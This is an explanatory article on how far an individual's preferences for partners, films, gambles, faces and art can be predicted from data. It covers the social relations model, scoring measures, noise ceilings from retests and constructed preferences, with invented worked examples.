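# Limits on Predicting an Individual's Personal Preferences from Data

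## What it means to predict one person's preference

Predicting a personal preference means using data about a person to estimate how much they will like something they have not yet encountered, such as a film, a face, a possible partner or a chatbot's answer. Matchmaking services attempt this with questionnaires, and streaming services with viewing histories. Researchers now also ask language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate more of it, to answer as a particular person would. All of these efforts have limits. Better methods or data would remove some of them, but others come from the preferences themselves.

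A prediction about a person can be correct without reflecting anything specific to that person. Someone who recommends the year's most popular film to every acquaintance will please many of them without knowing any of them well. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel point out in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* that it may be easy to identify the most attractive person in your circle, but it is much harder to find someone who especially appeals to you and to whom you especially appeal. Shared taste is the part of liking on which people agree. Idiosyncratic preference is what remains after allowing for how popular the thing is and how generously the person tends to rate things. In *How Do People Feel About Mates?*, Eastwick and Joel (2025) divide the research on romantic partners in much the same way, into what people like on average and what some people like more than others do.

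### Splitting a rating into parts

Psychologists separate the two with the social relations model, a statistical method for data in which several people each rate several others. It treats every rating as a sum:

rating = grand mean + actor effect + partner effect + relationship effect + noise

The grand mean is the average of all the ratings. The actor effect is how much the rater tends to like others in general, and the partner effect is how much others in general tend to like the person being rated. The relationship effect is how much this rater likes this person beyond what those two tendencies predict. (Some researchers write "perceiver" and "target" for actor and partner.) *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating* (Baxter, Maxwell and colleagues, 2022) uses the words choosiness, popularity and compatibility, and gives the example of Sally, who finds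 most of her dating pool unappealing, and Joe, whom few people want. Sally may still be drawn to Joe, perhaps because both love Akira Kurosawa's films. Her low actor effect and his low partner effect predict a low rating, and the relationship effect is the amount by which her actual rating exceeds that prediction.

In this invented example of the arithmetic, Ana, Bea and Cora each meet Dev, Emil and Finn and rate each of them from 1 to 9. The number in brackets is the relationship effect.

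| | Dev | Emil | Finn | Rater's mean | Actor effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 (+1) | 5 (−1) | 4 (0) | 6 | +1 |
| Bea | 6 (−1) | 5 (0) | 4 (+1) | 5 | 0 |
| Cora | 6 (0) | 5 (+1) | 1 (−1) | 4 | −1 |
| Mean received | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | |
| Partner effect | +2 | 0 | −2 | | |

The grand mean is 5. Ana's ratings average one point above it and the ratings Dev receives average two points above it, so Ana's expected rating of Dev is 5 + 1 + 2 = 8. She gives him a 9, and the extra point is the relationship effect. Bea's rating of Finn also has a relationship effect of +1. She gives him a 4, her lowest rating of anyone, but her expected rating of him is 3, based on her average and the low ratings Finn usually receives. A relationship effect is the difference between the actual and expected ratings, so a high rating alone does not show one.

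Squaring each rating's distance from the grand mean and adding up the squares gives a total of 36, which can be split to show how much each part matters. The actor effects account for 6 of that (+1, 0 and −1, each squared and counted three times), the partner effects for 24 and the relationship effects for 6. Rounded, the shares of the variance are 17% actor, 67% partner and 17% relationship.

Suppose a matchmaking program has learned only how popular each man is, and predicts that every woman will rate Dev 7, Emil 5 and Finn 3. These predictions explain two thirds of the variation in the ratings, and they identify every woman's first choice correctly, since all three women like Dev best. But they contain no information about personal fit, so the program would make the same predictions for Ana if she had never filled in a form.

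Learning the actor effects as well would raise the program to 83%, but that wouldn't help with matching either. Knowing that Ana is generous raises her predicted rating for all three men equally, so their order stays the same. Actor effects are also ambiguous. Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov (2022), in *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, note that two people may put faces in the same order while one gives higher numbers, and one cannot tell from the ratings whether that person likes the faces more or reads the scale differently. They find the part specific to one rater and one face easier to interpret, since it captures cases where one person prefers the first of two faces and another prefers the second. In the invented table, however, the relationship effects arise even though every woman ranks the men in the same order, because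 the women differ in how far apart they place them.

The shares in the table above describe only those nine ratings, which are too few to generalize from. An average over three people still reflects some of each person's quirks, so some of the relationship variance is counted as actor and partner variance, inflating both. Kenny, in *Mathematics of the SRM*, demonstrates this with six people who all rate one another. The variance of their estimated actor effects is 1.772. When Kenny treats the same data as groups of five, the variance rises to 1.894, and with groups of four it rises to 2.112. Estimating the variance for an unlimited number of partners corrects the inflation and gives 1.306 whatever the group size. A similar correction changes the shares in the table to about 9% actor, 64% partner and 27% remainder.

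### Telling personal fit from noise

That remainder contains both the relationship effect and noise. Ana's extra point for Dev may express a real liking, or she may have been in a good mood, or hesitated between 8 and 9 and picked one. With only one rating per pair, these can't be separated. Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses*, show that a better estimation method can't solve this, because with a single variable, relationship effects take the same place in the equations as measurement error.

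Measuring more than once can show whether the 17% is idiosyncratic preference or noise. Suppose the three women meet the same men again a week later and the ratings are now 9, 6 and 3 from Ana, 7, 5 and 3 from Bea, and 5, 4 and 3 from Cora. Every actor effect and partner effect is the same as before. Ana again gives Dev a point more than expected. But Cora, who gave Finn a point less than expected the first time, now gives him a point more, and Bea's ratings now all match what was expected. Across all nine pairs, the leftovers from the two weeks have a correlation of zero. On this evidence the 17% was noise, and a program that had learned it perfectly would have learned nothing about the women's tastes. If the leftovers had repeated, the 17% would have been idiosyncratic preference.

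Researchers can take the second measurement on the same day by using more than one question or scale. Locke (2016), in *Social Relations Model*, allows for several scales as well as several meetings. Joel and colleagues asked their speed daters after each date whether they liked the person, felt sexually attracted, and were likely to say yes to another meeting. In *One-size-fits-all or friend-specific?*, a study of how friends support each other, Alsayed Hasan, Jiwa and colleagues (2026) had observers give each conversation an overall score for a type of support as well as scores for specific behaviours. They counted as relationship variance only what the two kinds of score had in common. This takes less effort than a second meeting, but answers given at the same time reflect the same mood, so a passing mood about one date can still be mistaken for personal fit. Repeating the question later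 helps to detect this error, though the person's feelings may really have changed in between. However researchers estimate the noise, it also limits how accurate any predictor can be.

### How to score a prediction

Studies of preference report their success in several different units, and the same predictor can look strong in one and worthless in another.

**Correlation** runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predictions and outcomes rise and fall together. The popularity-only program's predictions have a correlation of 0.82 with the nine ratings in the table. Correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall, so it would still be 0.82 if the program added three points to every prediction.

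**Variance explained** does count such errors. It compares the predictor's squared errors with those from always guessing the mean. Guessing the mean of 5 every time gives squared errors totaling 36, and the popularity-only program's total 12, so the program explains 1 − 12/36, or 67%, of the variance. When a prediction has no error of level or scale, variance explained is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.1 amounts to 1%. Variance explained can also be negative. A program that predicted 6 for every pair would have squared errors totaling 45, which gives −25%.

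For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether two people both want to meet again, a common measure is the **AUC**, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two of five dates end in a match, and the predictor gave those two scores of 0.8 and 0.4 and the other three 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The match has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a match and a non-match, so the AUC is 0.83.

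The AUC measures only how well predictions rank cases. *On the Uses and Abuses of Regression Models* distinguishes this from calibration, which is how closely stated confidence agrees with how often the predictions prove right. If a well-calibrated service gives each of ten dates a 30% chance of a match, about three should match. A service could rank every date correctly and still greatly overstate each one's chance of a match.

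Measures of predictive accuracy mean little unless they are calculated on new data, because a flexible enough model can fit the accidents of its training sample. *Description, prediction and causation* reports a simulation in which a researcher generated 51 unrelated random variables for 100 imaginary cases and used 50 of them to predict the last. The true variance explained was zero, but the model appeared to explain 60%. Keeping only the four best predictors still gave 18%, with a very small p-value, which is usually taken as a sign of a real finding. The safeguard is to fit the model on some of the data and test it on the rest.

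When people rate other people, what a test measures depends on which ratings the researcher holds back. If the test set contains one of Ana's three ratings and the training set contains the other two, the test measures how well the model predicts for someone it already has data on. A matchmaking service has no ratings from a new customer, so a fair test of its method would hold back every rating Ana made.

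The **baseline** is the accuracy that a predictor reaches with no knowledge of the individual. Suppose 8 dates in 100 end in a match. A program that always answers "no match" is right 92% of the time. A second program picks out ten dates as promising and is right about five of them. It makes eight errors, five wrong picks and three missed matches, so it is also right 92% of the time. The two programs have the same accuracy, although the second found most of the matches and the first found none. The AUC does distinguish them, because a program that gives every date the same score gets 0.5. The same problem has long been known in medicine. In an example from Google's guidance for developers, a program sorts 100 tumours with 91% accuracy while missing eight of the nine malignant ones, and calling every tumour benign would have scored just as well.

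For personal preference, the most important baseline is popularity. In the invented table, a list of the men's average scores is enough to explain two thirds of the variance. The cleanest test is therefore to subtract the grand mean, the actor effect and the partner effect from each rating, and have the model predict the remainder. The popularity-only program would score zero on this test. Joel and colleagues used this approach with their speed daters.

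### Why partner choice is the main case

Research on romantic partners has gone further than research on other tastes, such as music or wallpaper, in separating personal fit from popularity. People also care a great deal about the outcome. Eastwick and Joel note that how people feel about their partner predicts breakup, divorce, health and mortality.

Some dating services sell predictions of this kind. Customers fill in questionnaires about their values, personality and wishes, and an algorithm selects possible partners. Many companies claim that the resulting pairs are especially likely to "click" when they meet, and some claim to predict long-term compatibility. Joel and colleagues note that an algorithm that could predict only who tends to like others and who tends to be liked could still improve the pool by leaving out people who want nobody or whom nobody wants. That would be useful,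 but customers pay for a match chosen for them in particular, which requires predicting relationship effects.

The strongest reason is the design of the studies. At a typical speed-dating event, every woman talks to every man for about four minutes, and they rate each other straight afterwards. At an event for men only, each man can meet all the others. Either way, the ratings fill the whole table, as in the case of Ana, Bea and Cora, so all the effects can be computed. Ordinary records of taste are rarely this complete. People choose which films to watch, so a film's ratings come mostly from those who expected to enjoy it, and its average is a weaker guide to how everyone else would feel.

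Married couples are even less useful for measuring compatibility. In *Mate Evaluation Theory*, Eastwick, Finkel and Joel imagine a woman, Patty, who reports how satisfied she is with her husband, Tomás. Her answer depends on how easily she is satisfied, how satisfying a husband Tomás would be to anyone, and how well the two suit each other. Researchers cannot separate these three influences, because Patty has only one husband to rate and Tomás has only one wife to rate him.

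Partner choice is more complicated than film choice because the other person has preferences too. A match takes two ratings, and Dev may or may not share Ana's special liking for him. The social relations model treats the two likings as separate relationship effects and estimates the correlation between them. The ratings still come from four-minute speed dates and measure desire at the very start, so they bear directly on the promise that two people will be attracted to each other at first, and much less on the promise that they will stay together.

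## Noise, missing information and the highest accuracy any predictor can reach

A matchmaking service could make the best possible use of its customers' forms and still be wrong about what many of them want, because the forms leave things out and people don't always give the same answer twice. Breaking squared error into its parts helps show how much error would remain.

### Error that a better model can remove, and error that it can't

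Suppose 400 people fill in a film service's form identically, then watch the same film and rate it from 1 to 10. A hundred of them give it a 3, a hundred a 5, a hundred a 7 and a hundred a 9. The service can't tell them apart, so it has to predict the same rating for all of them. Predicting their mean rating, 6, gives squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5. Predicting 7 gives an average of 6, and predicting 8 gives 9. In each case, the average squared error is 5 plus the square of the distance between the prediction and the mean.

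This holds in general. Let X be the inputs (here, the form), Y the outcome, f(X) the prediction, and m(X) the average outcome among everyone with the same inputs. The error has two parts:

Y − f(X) = [Y − m(X)] + [m(X) − f(X)]

Squaring this gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. Among people with identical inputs, the second bracket is a constant and the first averages zero, because m(X) is their mean. The product therefore averages zero as well, which leaves

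average of (Y − f(X))² = average of (m(X) − f(X))² + average of Var(Y | X)

The first term on the right is the model's own error, which more training data or a better algorithm can reduce. The second is the irreducible variance. It doesn't contain the prediction f, so no choice of model can change it.

The word "irreducible" is a little misleading, because the quantity depends on X. Suppose the service adds a question to its form about whether people enjoy slow films, and everyone who gave a 7 or a 9 says yes while everyone who gave a 3 or a 5 says no. The service can now predict 8 for the first group and 4 for the second, which cuts the average squared error from 5 to 1. The new question has removed four fifths of the "irreducible" variance, which a better algorithm could not have reduced using the old form.

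Measuring the same thing more carefully can help too. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026), a paper on clinical prediction, calculates how much repeating a noisy test helps when its score is used to sort people into two classes. The highest possible accuracy rises with each repeat and levels off at what an error-free score would allow. As an invented example, suppose the error-free scores of the two classes lie two standard deviations apart, and half of the variance within each class is measurement error. One test then allows 76% accuracy, the average of two tests 79%, and the average of four 81%. More repeats cannot raise accuracy above 84%, because the classes overlap even on error-free scores, and only a different measurement could separate them further.

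### Noise, unmeasured causes and events still to come

Suppose Ana has dinner with Dev and then rates him much higher than a service had predicted. She may have been in an unusually good mood when she rated him. Dev may remind her of someone she once loved, which was true before the dinner but which nobody had recorded. Or the waiter may have spilled wine on them both, and they laughed about it for an hour.

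Each of these sources of error needs a different remedy. Asking Ana again on other days would average out her mood. A better questionnaire might have picked up the resemblance. The spilled wine couldn't have been known before the dinner, but a service that asked afterward how the evening went could use that information.

The boundaries between the three depend on what data a predictor has. Ana's mood is noise for a service that has only her rating, but an ordinary input for one that asks her how she is feeling.

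Asking people the same question twice, as in the invented retest of Ana, Bea and Cora, reveals only the noise. If Ana rates Dev again a week later, the resemblance and the spilled wine push both ratings up, so they look like part of a steady liking. Suppose the ratings that people give after a first date vary for these reasons:

| Source of the variation | Share of variance | Highest correlation for a predictor that knows this and everything above it |
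|---|---|---|
| Facts on the forms | 30% | 0.55 |
| Facts that existed but that nobody recorded | 25% | 0.74 |
| Events during the date | 25% | 0.89 |
| Noise in the rating | 20% | 1.00 |

A retest would show a reliability of 0.80, which limits any predictor's correlation with measured attraction to 0.89, the square root of 0.80. Nobody predicting before the date could reach that limit. Even a perfect questionnaire would reach only 0.74, and the best possible use of the existing forms would reach only 0.55. The retest gives an outer limit, and the real limit for a particular task may be far lower.

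### Why the ceiling is a square root

The outer limit itself follows from a few lines of algebra. Write a rating as Y = T + e, where T is the person's steady liking and e is passing noise. Someone who answers twice gives T + e₁ and then T + e₂. If the noise is unrelated to T and starts afresh each time, the two sets of answers have only T in common. Their covariance is therefore Var(T), and the test-retest reliability, which is the correlation between them, is

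reliability = Var(T) / [Var(T) + Var(e)]

A perfect predictor would know T and would output exactly that. Its covariance with one day's ratings is again Var(T). Dividing by the two standard deviations turns this into a correlation:

Var(T) / [SD(T) × SD(Y)] = SD(T) / SD(Y) = √reliability

If Var(T) is 64 and Var(e) is 36, the reliability is 0.64, and the perfect predictor's correlation is 64 / (8 × 10), or 0.80, which is the noise ceiling. A model could therefore predict people's answers better than their own earlier answers do. Hill, Stead and colleagues (1995) explain in *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* that comparing two answers from the same person includes the noise in both, while comparing the truth with an answer includes only the noise in that answer.

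When the score is variance explained, the ceiling is the reliability itself, 0.64 in this example. *VIPBench* (2026), a test of how well models match human judgments of whether two recordings have the same speaker, takes its reliability of 0.705 as the highest variance explained that a model can reach. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity* (2026) uses the square root of the reliability because it scores its models by correlation. The two methods are consistent, since explaining 0.705 of the variance means a correlation of 0.84. Comparing a model's correlation with the reliability instead of its square root makes the model look closer to perfect than it is.

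Both ceilings apply to predictions of an average person. In each study, the researchers split the participants into two random halves and correlated the halves' average answers. If one listener reliably hears two voices as the same while everyone else hears them as different, this method treats that listener's answers as noise, even though they are what a prediction about that listener should capture. To find a ceiling for predictions about individuals, researchers have to ask the same individuals again.

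The ceiling also falls, sometimes steeply, when the target is idiosyncratic preference alone. In the invented speed-dating table, the corrected shares of variance were about 9% actor (generosity), 64% partner (popularity) and 27% remainder. Suppose a retest showed that 20 of those 27 points were noise. The ratings as a whole would have a reliability of 0.80 and a ceiling of 0.89. But subtracting popularity and generosity removes most of the signal and none of the noise, so the remainder's reliability would be 7/27, or 0.26, and its ceiling 0.51. A correlation of 0.4 would therefore be very good for a model predicting this remainder, although it would be poor for one predicting whole ratings.

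Predictors can be noisy too, since training the same neural network several times gives slightly different predictions each time. *Non-identifiability of Explanations* allows for this by multiplying the human reliability by the model's before taking the square root. If reliability is 0.64 for the people and 0.81 for the model, the ceiling drops from 0.80 to 0.72.

A noise ceiling is an estimate, and often a rough one. *AVID* (2026), a brain-imaging dataset with two responses to each stimulus, describes its own ceilings as coarse checks on repeatability rather than precise upper bounds. When people are retested, some repeat an answer because they remember it, which makes the reliability look too high. Real changes in taste between tests make it look too low, and a model with up-to-date information could then beat the estimated ceiling.

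### The ceiling for two-option questions

For questions with two options, the usual score is plain accuracy, and the square-root rule doesn't apply. Suppose Bea answers 100 of these questions twice and gives the same answer both times on 80 of them. How many of her answers could a perfect predictor get right?

The highest accuracy a predictor can reach depends on which questions a person answers inconsistently. She might have a firm preference on 60 of 100 questions and none on the other 40, where she picks between two options at random. If asked again, she would repeat her answers to all 60 and, by chance, to about 20 of the 40, or about 80% overall. A perfect predictor would get the 60 right and about half of the 40, so it would also score about 80%.

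Or she might lean equally strongly towards one answer on every question. If p is her chance of giving the answer she leans towards, her chance of giving the same answer twice is p² + (1 − p)². Setting that to 0.80 gives p = 0.887. A predictor that always names the answer she leans towards would be right 89% of the time.

These are the two extremes. On a single question, the perfect predictor's accuracy exceeds Bea's self-consistency by

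p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is zero when p is 0.5 or 1 and positive in between, so the perfect predictor's accuracy is never lower than her self-consistency. For a fixed average consistency, its accuracy is highest when the inconsistency is spread evenly. For someone who answers the same way 80% of the time, the highest possible accuracy is therefore between 80% and about 89%.

Asking every question two or three times can't show whether a person's inconsistency is concentrated in some questions or spread evenly across all of them. In both cases, all three answers would agree on 70% of the questions. The difference appears only when each question is asked four times, which few studies do. All four answers would then agree on 65% of the questions if the inconsistency is concentrated and on 62% if it is spread evenly.

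Many researchers who test digital twins (language models that answer as a particular person would) divide the model's accuracy by the person's self-consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) explains that a score of 1.0 on this scale means the model predicts people's answers as well as their own answers from two weeks earlier do. A perfect predictor can score higher than that. If Bea's inconsistency is spread evenly, a perfect predictor would score 1.11, while a model that gets 80 of her 100 answers right would score 1.0 despite missing about nine that it could have got right. The division makes a model look closer to the best possible accuracy than it is, unless all her inconsistency comes from pure coin tosses.

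It also doesn't correct for the baseline. If the most common answer to each question matches Bea's 70% of the time, a program that always gives that answer, using no data about her, scores 0.70/0.80, or 0.88.

### How consistently people rate films

Hill and colleagues were among the first to look for this kind of noise in film ratings. Their email recommendation service at Bellcore, an American telephone research company, held 55,000 film ratings from 291 people, on a scale from 1 to 10. Six weeks after the first ratings came in, the researchers asked 100 early users to rate the same list again. Only 22 did, and three of those had evidently sent back copies of their original answers. For the other 19, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.83, which gives a ceiling of 0.91.

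The service's own predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with people's ratings. They explained 38% of the variance out of a possible 83%, so noise was not the main limit on their accuracy. The 0.83 may overstate how consistent most people's individual tastes are. People who volunteer to go through a list of hundreds of films a second time are probably more careful than most, and some of the consistency in whole ratings comes from nearly everyone agreeing that certain films are good.

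Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, had people rate films in three separate sessions. The typical difference between one person's ratings of the same film, measured as a root mean square, ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 stars out of five. This difference overstates the smallest error a predictor could make, because both ratings contain noise and their difference has twice the variance of the noise in either one. The noise in a single rating is the difference divided by √2, which comes to between 0.39 and 0.58 stars. The system that won the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings, had a typical error of about 0.86 stars. That is close to 0.82 but well above 0.58, which seems to leave room for a more accurate system.

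Designers of recommender systems call this limit the "magic barrier". Bellogín, Said and de Vries, in *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, trace the name to Herlocker and colleagues, who had wondered whether recommenders were reaching it. Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, derive the barrier from the same split of squared error as above. The inputs are the person and the film, and the best possible predictor outputs the average rating that person would give that film over many repeats. Its mean squared error is the average variance of the noise in people's ratings, and the barrier is the square root of that error.

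Two estimates of the barrier use the same data from Moviepilot, a commercial film site. In the spring of 2011, 306 of its users gave 6,299 new opinions on films they had already rated, covering 2,329 titles. The procedure in the 2018 paper takes the noise to be half the difference between a user's two ratings of a film. Bellogín and colleagues take the whole difference, so their estimate is twice as high. If the noise is independent each time, the right figure is the difference divided by √2, which makes the first estimate about 29% too low and the second about 41% too high.

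The highest accuracy a predictor can reach also differs from person to person. Bellogín and colleagues found that people whose ratings vary widely among films of the same kind also tend to be less consistent when they rate the same films again. The correlation was 0.40 when films were grouped by genre and 0.46 when they were grouped by emotion keywords. The researchers also divided Moviepilot's users into a steadier half and a more erratic half, and trained one recommender on everyone. Its typical error was 20 points out of 100 for the steadier half and 26 for the other. Treating all films as one group gave a correlation of 0.43, so the grouping may matter little. The measure may mostly identify people who use more of the scale, which by itself makes their ratings harder to predict.

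Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, had people rate the same film trailers several times. 35% gave the same rating every time, about half used two different ratings, and 15% used three or more. The researchers then scored three recommenders against each round of ratings. The order of the three changed from round to round, and the best possible recommender, built from people's average ratings, came last in some rounds.

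This matters more in small tests. By Jasberg and Sizov's formula, if everyone is equally noisy, the barrier has a standard deviation equal to the noise divided by √(2N), where N is the number of ratings. With 200 ratings, that is 5% of the barrier, enough to change the ranking of systems with similar scores. With the 2.8 million ratings in the Netflix test set, it is about 0.04%, so only the ranking of nearly tied systems is in doubt.

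Retests can be used to clean up the data a recommender learns from, as well as to estimate the limits on its accuracy. Amatriain and three colleagues used second ratings this way in *Rate it again* (ACM RecSys, 2009). Noise in the training ratings adds to the model's own error, but it can be averaged away, unlike noise in the ratings used to test the model.

Some newer studies have no retest. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) reused data from an earlier survey in which 301 young smokers each rated ten messages about quitting on five-point scales. The best models matched between 45% and 49% of the ratings exactly, but nobody can tell how close that is to the limit because no one rated a message twice. In studies that do include a retest, people are fairly consistent but far from perfectly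 so. The figures Kinzinger and Hartmann give for Twin-2K-500, a set of survey answers from 2,058 Americans, imply that respondents' agreement with themselves two weeks later was about 0.82, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses.

### How consistently people choose between gambles

For over 70 years, economists have asked people the same question twice, usually a choice between two gambles for money. Gambles are a useful comparison with films because they rule out one reason for a changed answer, that the person saw the film again between the two questions.

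Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, showed people 50 pairs of gambles four times each. They paid out on one randomly chosen decision, so people had a reason to pick what they preferred. They excluded 11 participants who seemed not to be paying attention and three pairs used as attention checks, which left 155 people and 47 pairs. Any two of the same person's answers to the same pair agreed 80.7% of the time. An earlier experiment by Hey (2001), with a similar set of gambles, found 89.8% agreement but compared only consecutive rounds.

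By the arithmetic above, a consistency of 80.7% means that the highest accuracy a perfect predictor could reach is between 81% and 89%. Changing the order of the questions did not affect consistency, so the inconsistency seems to come mostly from the people themselves rather than from what they had just seen.

Where the ceiling lies in that range depends on whether people waver a little on every question or a lot on a few. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) found that they waver a lot on a few. When participants were asked the same question three times with other questions in between, 90% changed their answer at least once. Almost all of the changes came on what the paper calls "hard" questions, where neither gamble is clearly better, and people hardly ever switched on the others. That pattern puts the ceiling towards the bottom of the range.

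Even when participants knew they were getting the same question three times in a row, 71% switched answers. About 29% were willing to pay a small fee to have a coin decide for them. Most of those who switched on consecutive questions said they did so on purpose, often to spread their risk. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that much of what looks like noise comes from people deliberately varying their choices.

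Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, pointing out that the earlier experiment used only very close and very lopsided pairs, so it couldn't separate "hard" from "nearly equal in value". In three new experiments with many intermediate pairs, people's choices became steadily less consistent as the values they placed on the two gambles got closer. Some chose a coin toss when they could, but how often they did so didn't match how often they changed their answers to repeated questions. When the coin toss cost money, people chose it only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of 221 participants never did.

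The newer experiments look better designed to settle the question, at least for gambles. But both sides agree that people are inconsistent mostly on close calls, and this matters more for prediction than the dispute does. Someone who deliberately picks each option half the time is as hard to predict on any one occasion as someone whose judgment is noisy, and a model can at best give the odds for either. If Alós-Ferrer and colleagues are right, wrong predictions also do the least harm on close calls, because the person would have been nearly as happy with the other option. A recommender whose accuracy can't exceed 80% might still leave people satisfied much more than 80% of the time.

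### Preferences that form when someone asks

The ceilings so far all assume a steady liking, T, underneath the noise. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic cast doubt on this with pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1, while the riskier bet gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. On average they are worth almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 experiment, nearly three quarters of the 173 participants priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one.

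Noise can't easily explain this, because it would produce reversals in both directions about equally often, and the opposite reversal was much rarer. The usual explanation is that people give more weight to the chance of winning when they choose, and more to the size of the prize when they have to name a sum of money. On this view, people often have no existing preference to report, so they construct one when asked, based on whatever the question draws their attention to, especially when the options are unfamiliar or involve a trade-off.

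In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the fifteen pairs, he or she used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, including those they said only afterwards that they had suspected. In the other cases, they explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected, sometimes citing features that only that face had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. In later experiments, people who had accepted a swapped face became more likely to choose it when they saw the pair again.

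Choice blindness is strong evidence against trusting the reasons people give, but weaker evidence that they had no preference in the first place. Someone can mildly prefer one face to another and still forget which photograph they pointed to a few seconds ago, or be reluctant to accuse an experimenter of cheating. The faces also belonged to strangers, and the choice had no consequences.

In 2008, the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson objected more broadly that experiments on constructed preference tend to use finely balanced options, where a small influence can change the answer. Simonson argued that people also have lasting dispositions that show up once they experience the thing itself. The retests partly support this. Hill and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 after six weeks, which would not have been possible if people made up their opinions of films from nothing each time.

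The economist Charles Plott suggested a compromise, that people discover their preferences through practice. Spicer and colleagues' results only partly fit this idea. Their participants became more consistent over the four rounds, but their choices moved towards simple rules of thumb and came no closer to maximizing expected value, or expected utility, which also allows for attitudes to risk. Consistency can grow because people have found out what they want or because they have found a quick way of answering, and a retest can't distinguish the two.

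If preferences are steady but noisy, ratings, choices and prices all measure the same T. A learner can pool them to average out the errors, and the noise ceiling is the limit on accuracy that it appears to be. If people construct preferences on the spot, the learner must also account for how each question was asked. A model trained on choices between bets may predict further choices very well but get the order of people's prices for the bets backwards. A retest in a single format wouldn't reveal this, because people can be highly consistent in both their choices and their prices while the two disagree. To detect it, researchers would have to ask the same people in both formats and compare the agreement between formats with the agreement within each.

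The construction of preferences also makes a good score harder to interpret. If telling people "this is the one you chose" can change what they choose later, telling them "this is the one you'll like" may do the same. A service that shows customers its predictions before they rate anything can then look accurate partly because the customers believed the predictions.

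## How much of taste is shared and how much is personal

A noise ceiling can be high even when there is little personal taste to predict. If everyone agreed about which faces are attractive, average ratings would reach the ceiling, and knowing the individual would add nothing. Personal prediction is worth attempting only where people's tastes consistently differ, and they differ much more about some things than others.

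### Separating personal taste from shared taste and noise

Researchers measure steady disagreement by having many people rate the same items twice, as in the invented retest of Ana, Bea and Cora. They then split the ratings as in the social relations model, with pictures in place of the people being rated. Shared taste corresponds to the partner effect, and personal taste to the relationship effect.

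In an online experiment on beauty that included some extreme cases, separate groups of about 40 people rated faces, computer-generated 3-D objects, or grids of randomly coloured squares, rating each item twice. For faces, the average correlation was 0.62 between a person's first and second ratings and 0.34 between different people's ratings. For the objects, people were nearly as consistent with themselves (0.49), but the correlation between different people was almost exactly zero. A list of the most popular objects would therefore be useless for predicting what someone likes, though a predictor could learn each person's preferences. For the grids, both correlations were close to zero, so there were hardly any preferences to learn. A single round of ratings would not have distinguished the objects from the grids, because people disagreed about both.

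In this design, people may repeat their first answers from memory. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* tested for this and found that memory contributes little to the agreement between repeated beauty ratings.

### Faces, paintings and voices

The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp applied this design to faces in 2006 and found that shared and personal taste mattered about equally. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, repeated the experiment in Vienna and added abstract paintings. Ninety-five women rated 100 men's faces and 100 paintings from 1 to 7, and came back a week later to do it again. Among the women who rated by their own taste, the variance split as follows:

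| | Faces | Abstract paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 45% | 16% |
| Personal taste | 26% | 47% |
| General generosity | 10% | 13% |
| Noise | 18% | 23% |

Differences between the two sessions account for the last 1% or 2%.

These figures show how much a predictor could gain from knowing the individual. Two women's ratings of the same pictures correlate only because of shared taste. By the algebra behind the noise ceiling, a perfect popularity list would therefore correlate with one woman's ratings at the square root of the correlation between two women. That correlation was about 0.5 for faces and 0.2 for paintings, so the list would reach about 0.71 and 0.45. The women's consistency with themselves was 0.80 for faces and 0.71 for paintings, which puts the ceilings at 0.89 and 0.84. Knowing the individual could therefore improve predictions in both cases, but far more for paintings.

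Average ratings can hide differences in personal taste because averaging cancels them out. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, was 0.92 for the paintings, but it measures how dependable the group's average is, not how closely individuals agree. With k raters whose ratings have an average correlation of r, alpha is roughly kr / [1 + (k − 1)r], so 47 raters with an average correlation of only 0.2 would give an alpha of 0.92. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports a similar gap for a standard set of everyday photographs. The average beauty ratings from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.976, while the ratings from two individuals typically correlated at about 0.40. A model could predict the averages almost perfectly and still be only moderately good at predicting any one person's ratings.

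Leder and colleagues asked the other half of the women to ignore their own taste and judge what people in general would like. For faces, their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with those of the women who followed their own taste, but for paintings the correlation was only 0.64. Individual women also still consistently disagreed with each other about what others like. People seem to know the common standard for faces fairly well, but have a much vaguer idea of one for abstract art.

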